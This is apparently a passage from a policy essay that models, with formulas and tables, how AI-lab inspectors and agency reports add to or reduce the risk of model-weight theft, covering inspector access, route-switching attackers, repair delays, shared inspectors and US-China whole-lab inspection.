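The headcount argument weakens as a lab restricts access, but only when the added risk is measured as a share of the lab's remaining risk. One hypothetical lab has a 10% yearly theft risk and 200 people who can copy the weights, while another has reduced these to 1% and 20 people. If insiders account for 30% of the risk at both, the average person with access contributes 0.015 percentage points a year at either lab. Five inspectors of average risk would add 0.075 points at each, which is 0.75% of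 the first lab's risk and 7.5% of the second's.

Inspectors add no more risk at the safer lab, but there is less risk for them to remove. A 10% cut in risk removes 1 percentage point at a lab with a 10% risk and only 0.1 points at a lab with a 1% risk. The same applies to agency-side risk. If detailed reports added 0.25 points at both labs, inspectors would have to cut risk by 2.5% at the first lab and 25% at the second just to offset the reports. The reports would probably do less damage at the safer lab, since a thief would still have to get past its other defences, but that lab would have good reason to insist that they stay on its own machines.

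These results assume that the lab reduces the risk from outsiders by the same proportion as the risk from insiders. If it only shortened its access list from 200 people to 20, and each remaining person stayed as risky as before, insiders would account for 0.3 points and outsiders for 7. Five inspectors would then add about 1% to the total. However, a spy with only 20 people to choose from might try harder to recruit one of them, which would bring the result closer to the 7.5% in the table.

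A lab can avoid most of the problem by restricting inspectors as strictly as its own staff. If inspectors are a tenth as risky as employees because they can't copy the weights, five of them at the 20-person lab need a security gain of only 0.75% to offset the risk they add. Five inspectors with full access at the 200-person lab need the same gain.

The number of people with access may also differ between models at the same lab. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that companies identify internal models that pose more risk than their best public ones and strengthen security around those internal models. A lab that did this might have 500 people who could copy an older model and 20 who could copy its newest. Inspectors with the same access to both would add little risk for the older model but a lot for the newest, which a spy would probably rather have.

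### When theft is already likely

The break-even rule adds up individual risks, which slightly overstates the total because two people might steal the weights in the same year. If each person with access has an independent yearly chance *p* of causing a theft, the exact chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* + *k*)

The exact and simple formulas give nearly the same result when the risk is small. At a lab with 200 people and a 3% yearly risk from insiders, five more people of average risk add 0.074 percentage points by the exact formula and 0.075 by the simple one. But the difference becomes large when theft is likely. To show this, the next table sets *p* to 1%, nearly 70 times the earlier estimate for an average employee.

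| Employees with access | Yearly chance of insider theft | After adding five inspectors | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2% | 22.2% | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 63.4% | 65.2% | 1.8 points |
| 500 | 99.34% | 99.38% | 0.03 points |

One more insider raises the yearly chance of theft by *p* × (1 − *p*)^*N*, because that person makes a difference only if none of the others would have caused a theft that year. At the 500-person lab, there is almost never a year in which none of them would. Hackers and suppliers also reduce the difference an extra insider makes. If they were already 90% likely to cause a theft, the insider could matter only in the remaining 10% of cases.

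According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, leading developers concede that they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service. A few inspectors may make no difference if a state has made the theft a top priority, because it would get the weights anyway, but few attackers are that capable or committed. If the baseline chance of theft is 3% to 30% a year, an extra insider has at least 70% of the effect that the simple rule predicts.

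Near-certain theft would also make inspectors less useful. Halving the risk from each person at the 500-person lab would reduce the yearly chance of an insider theft only from 99.3% to 91.8%. Such a lab would need to rebuild its security, and an inspector's list of individual flaws would not help much. The lab would still have a reason to prevent further leaks, because after a state stole the model, a criminal group might steal it too and use it quite differently.

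### Attackers who change their route

A thief can respond to better defences by trying another way in. Suppose an attacker has a 6% chance of stealing the weights by remote intrusion and a 4% chance by recruiting an insider. With resources for only one attempt, the attacker will choose remote intrusion. If inspectors raise the chance of success through an insider to 5% but get nothing fixed, the theft risk stays at 6%, because remote intrusion is still the easier route.

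If the inspectors then help to halve the chance of a successful remote intrusion to 3%, the attacker will switch to recruiting an insider. The theft risk falls from 6% to 5%, a reduction of about 17%, although the inspectors could truthfully report a 50% improvement in network security. The risk would have fallen to 4% if the inspectors hadn't made the insider route easier. Because the attacker can switch routes, securing one route brings less benefit, and the inspectors' own access can matter more after they have made remote intrusion harder.

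The most capable states can try several routes at once. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes cyber-espionage organisations that employ hackers, saboteurs and agents who recruit people. These organisations could attempt a remote intrusion while approaching several employees. The risks from the different routes then roughly add up, as the break-even rule assumes, and closing one route removes nearly all the risk it accounted for. Switching routes is more of a problem with criminal groups and smaller states, which have to concentrate on one plan.

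Limits on outgoing data block many routes, so an attacker gains less by switching between them, but the limits have gaps. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report which concluded that all the new American AI data centres are vulnerable to Chinese espionage. An attacker who tampers with hardware in a data centre may be able to avoid controls that an inspector has carefully tested at the lab's headquarters.

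If five labs have equally useful models and inspectors make one of them hard to rob, a thief can switch to one of the other four. The inspected lab would benefit, but the chance that the thief gets a frontier model might hardly change. This is a reason to inspect all the leading labs to a similar standard.

### Repairs take time

Inspectors add risk as soon as they have access, but they can't reduce it until the lab fixes a flaw. The agency's files may also be most dangerous in the early months, when they describe many flaws the lab hasn't fixed yet. A lab could therefore be less secure in the first year of an inspection and more secure afterwards.

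Suppose all the repairs take effect after six months and then remove 10% of the baseline risk. If the inspectors and their agency add 0.5%, the accumulated benefit overtakes the accumulated harm a little over six months after they arrive. If they add 3%, this takes nearly nine months, and if they add 7.5%, two years. In general, the time required is *dL*/(*d* − *c*), where *L* is the delay before repairs take effect, and *d* and *c* are the risk removed and the risk added, as fractions of the baseline. If *c* is at least as large as *d*, the benefit never overtakes the harm.

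After two years, the systems that inspectors examined on arrival may no longer exist, and newer models will have replaced the weights the inspectors were trying to protect. A lab could shorten the delay by keeping engineers free to work on the first findings. It could also give inspectors access in stages, starting with permission lists and opening more sensitive systems only after fixing the flaws those lists reveal.

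The delay makes short visits look better than they did when judged only by what inspectors can find. Most of the risk an inspector adds ends when they leave, but a lasting repair helps for years. If a team raised the yearly risk by 3% for three months and its repairs lowered that risk by 10% for one year, it would remove more than 13 times as much risk as it added. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI could in principle work like this, although the project is not about weight security. The calculation overstates the benefit if the access list grows back, and it leaves out the risk from what inspectors remember after they leave.

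### Inspectors who cover several labs

An agency could station five inspectors at each of six labs, or send the same five to all six. The break-even rule gives the same result for both, because each lab has five inspectors either way, but recruiting one shared inspector would let a spy threaten all six labs instead of one.

Suppose each inspector has a 0.015% chance per year of causing a theft, the earlier estimate for an average employee. If the six labs have 30 inspectors in total, each working at only one lab, the chance that at least one lab loses its weights through an inspector is about 0.45% a year. If the labs share five inspectors, the chance falls to 0.075%, but one recruited inspector could steal the weights of all six labs. If a recruited inspector succeeds at every lab, the average number of labs robbed each year is the same under both arrangements.

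Whether shared inspectors are safer than separate ones depends on how much more harm a second stolen model would do. If one frontier model gives the thief nearly everything it wants, five shared inspectors are safer than 30 separate ones. If each lab's model has different uses, or the labs' own losses are the main concern, sharing inspectors has no such advantage. Spies would also try harder to recruit someone with access to six labs. If this tripled the risk from each shared inspector, the chance of at least one theft would be about 0.23%, still half that with separate inspectors, but the average number of labs robbed would be three times as high.

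Sharing inspectors also affects what they find. Five people divided among six labs give each lab less than one full-time inspector, so they will miss things that a resident team would notice. But *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* lists examining the same issue at several companies as one remedy for regulatory capture. An inspector who has seen five labs restrict access to their weights can tell when the sixth lab's reasons for not doing so are excuses. A reasonable compromise would be a small resident team at each lab and a few specialists who visit every lab without learning the details of every system.

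### Three designs

The table applies the break-even rule to three ways of inspecting a lab. It assumes that 200 people at the lab can copy the weights, the baseline risk of theft is 10% a year, and insiders account for 30% of that risk.

| Design | Inspectors (*k*) | Relative insider risk (*r*) | Agency-side risk (*a*) | Required gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted inspectors without weight access | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
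| Large team with broad access | 20 | 9 | 2.5% | 29.5% |
| Whole-lab inspection by the US and China | Any | Included in *a* | 50% | 50% |

**Vetted inspectors without weight access** have a relative risk of 0.5, higher than the 0.1 used earlier for outsiders who query models and read documents, because these inspectors would spend months studying how the lab protects its weights. The agency-side risk of 0.1% assumes that they leave their detailed notes at the lab. To offset the added risk, they need a security gain of only 0.5%, far below the 10% that capable government inspectors might achieve. At a lab with only 20 people on the access list, they would need about 3.9%.

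Private evaluators can also improve security more than they add risk if their access is narrow. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six METR staff at Anthropic use Anthropic's equipment and workspace. If they can't copy the weights, are a tenth as risky as employees who can, and keep only general conclusions in METR's files, a security gain of about 0.2% would offset the risk they add, and a gain of 1% would comfortably exceed it. The number of outsiders may grow, since Anthropic is in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. But even 30 evaluators with access this limited would need a gain of only about 0.6%.

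A team of 20 is about as large as a Federal Reserve team at a major bank. If each member had wider access than most researchers and devices the lab couldn't search, the team's inspections would need to produce a security gain of nearly 30% to offset the added risk, above the plausible maximum of 25%. The simple rule is too strict here because a repair that stops an engineer from stealing the weights would usually stop an inspector too. Allowing for this reduces the requirement to about 23%, which only an unusually successful inspection could achieve.

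Nearly all of this comes from the team's access rather than its size. If the lab gave 20 inspectors the same restricted access as the five in the table, the required gain would be 1.5%, plus whatever the agency's files added. A large team may need only two or three people to work near the weights, while the rest examine other matters.

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* favours a large, specialised team with extensive rights to information, including full access to a model's internal workings if necessary. But it recommends that supervisors do this work at the company's offices and don't take away a copy of the weights. The rule strongly supports that recommendation. If an agency with a 10% yearly chance of a serious breach had a copy, and half of such breaches exposed it, the agency would add 5 percentage points to the lab's yearly risk, more than any plausible amount of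 inspection could offset.

A small team can have broad access too. Leicht proposes in *Send Them In* that a few people from a private organisation permanently join a lab's Slack, examine its logs and talk to its executives. If each were twice as risky as an average employee with weight access, four such people would need a security gain of 1.2% to offset the risk they add, not counting the agency-side risk. Leicht expects staff to stop talking in a Slack channel if officials from an intelligence agency join it, so private evaluators might find more. They would also report directly to government agencies, which could ask the lab to act. This could bring a private team's security gain closer to that of inspectors with legal powers, though its reports would add to the agency-side risk.

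**Whole-lab inspection.** AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China let each other's inspectors into their frontier labs. The inspectors would check that both countries were keeping an agreement to slow AI development, which might, for example, ban AI systems from doing AI research on their own. They would have broad physical access to labs and data centres, and read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. They could question employees and use AI agents to search the records for violations.

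The essay accepts that this would make labs transparent to a rival country, but argues that little would change because states can already steal the labs' secrets easily. Employees move between labs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on Slack. A state can also bribe or threaten insiders, break into networks or hide spyware in hardware. If one country tried to race ahead, its rival would therefore soon catch up on research methods.

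There is good evidence that secrets leak even without spies. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in March 2026 a badly configured website system revealed information about Anthropic's Mythos Preview earlier than the company planned. Later that month, the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, became public by mistake.

But a lab can keep its weights on a few secured servers, as RAND points out, which it can't do with ideas. The public record fits this distinction, since the known losses from frontier labs' own systems are documents, messages and source code. Frequent leaks of ideas don't show that weights leak as often, although AI Frontiers mentions the theft of models as well as research.

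Whole-lab inspectors wouldn't need permission to copy the weights, but what they learned could help their government steal them. The earlier estimate was that a breach exposing detailed reports on a lab's weaknesses would raise its theft risk by 5 percentage points. A hacker would have to break into the agency to get those reports, but a foreign inspector could report directly to their government. If a Chinese inspector at an American lab learned as much as the reports contain, the lab's theft risk would rise by the full 5 points, from the 10% baseline to 15%. The security gain would probably be close to zero, since an inspector from a rival state has little reason to point out a weakness their government could use later. Even the 10% reduction in risk that American inspectors might achieve at the same lab would offset only 1 of the 5 points.

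Narrower access would reduce the damage. If foreign inspectors saw only records of computing use and training, and learned only general conclusions about security, the added risk might be 0.5 points, or 5% of the baseline. A 10% gain from American inspectors could then make up for it. However, inspectors who saw less would find it harder to detect banned research, and a foreign agent with physical access to a data centre could still attach a device.

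The slowdown could raise or lower the risk of theft. A state might steal less if it no longer feared falling behind, or if discovery of a theft would end the agreement. But if neither country could train much better models, the best existing weights would stay worth stealing for longer. AI Frontiers compares the proposal to the inspections in which American and Russian officials counted each other's nuclear warheads, but model weights can be copied and carried away, while warheads can't.

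A government might still choose whole-lab inspection, accepting a greater risk of theft to prevent a dangerous race. Amodei also proposes eventual coordination with authoritarian governments, but warns that verifying compliance would be difficult. A government that chooses whole-lab inspection should expect it to make the weights less secure, and should move the most valuable ones to systems that foreign inspectors can't physically reach.
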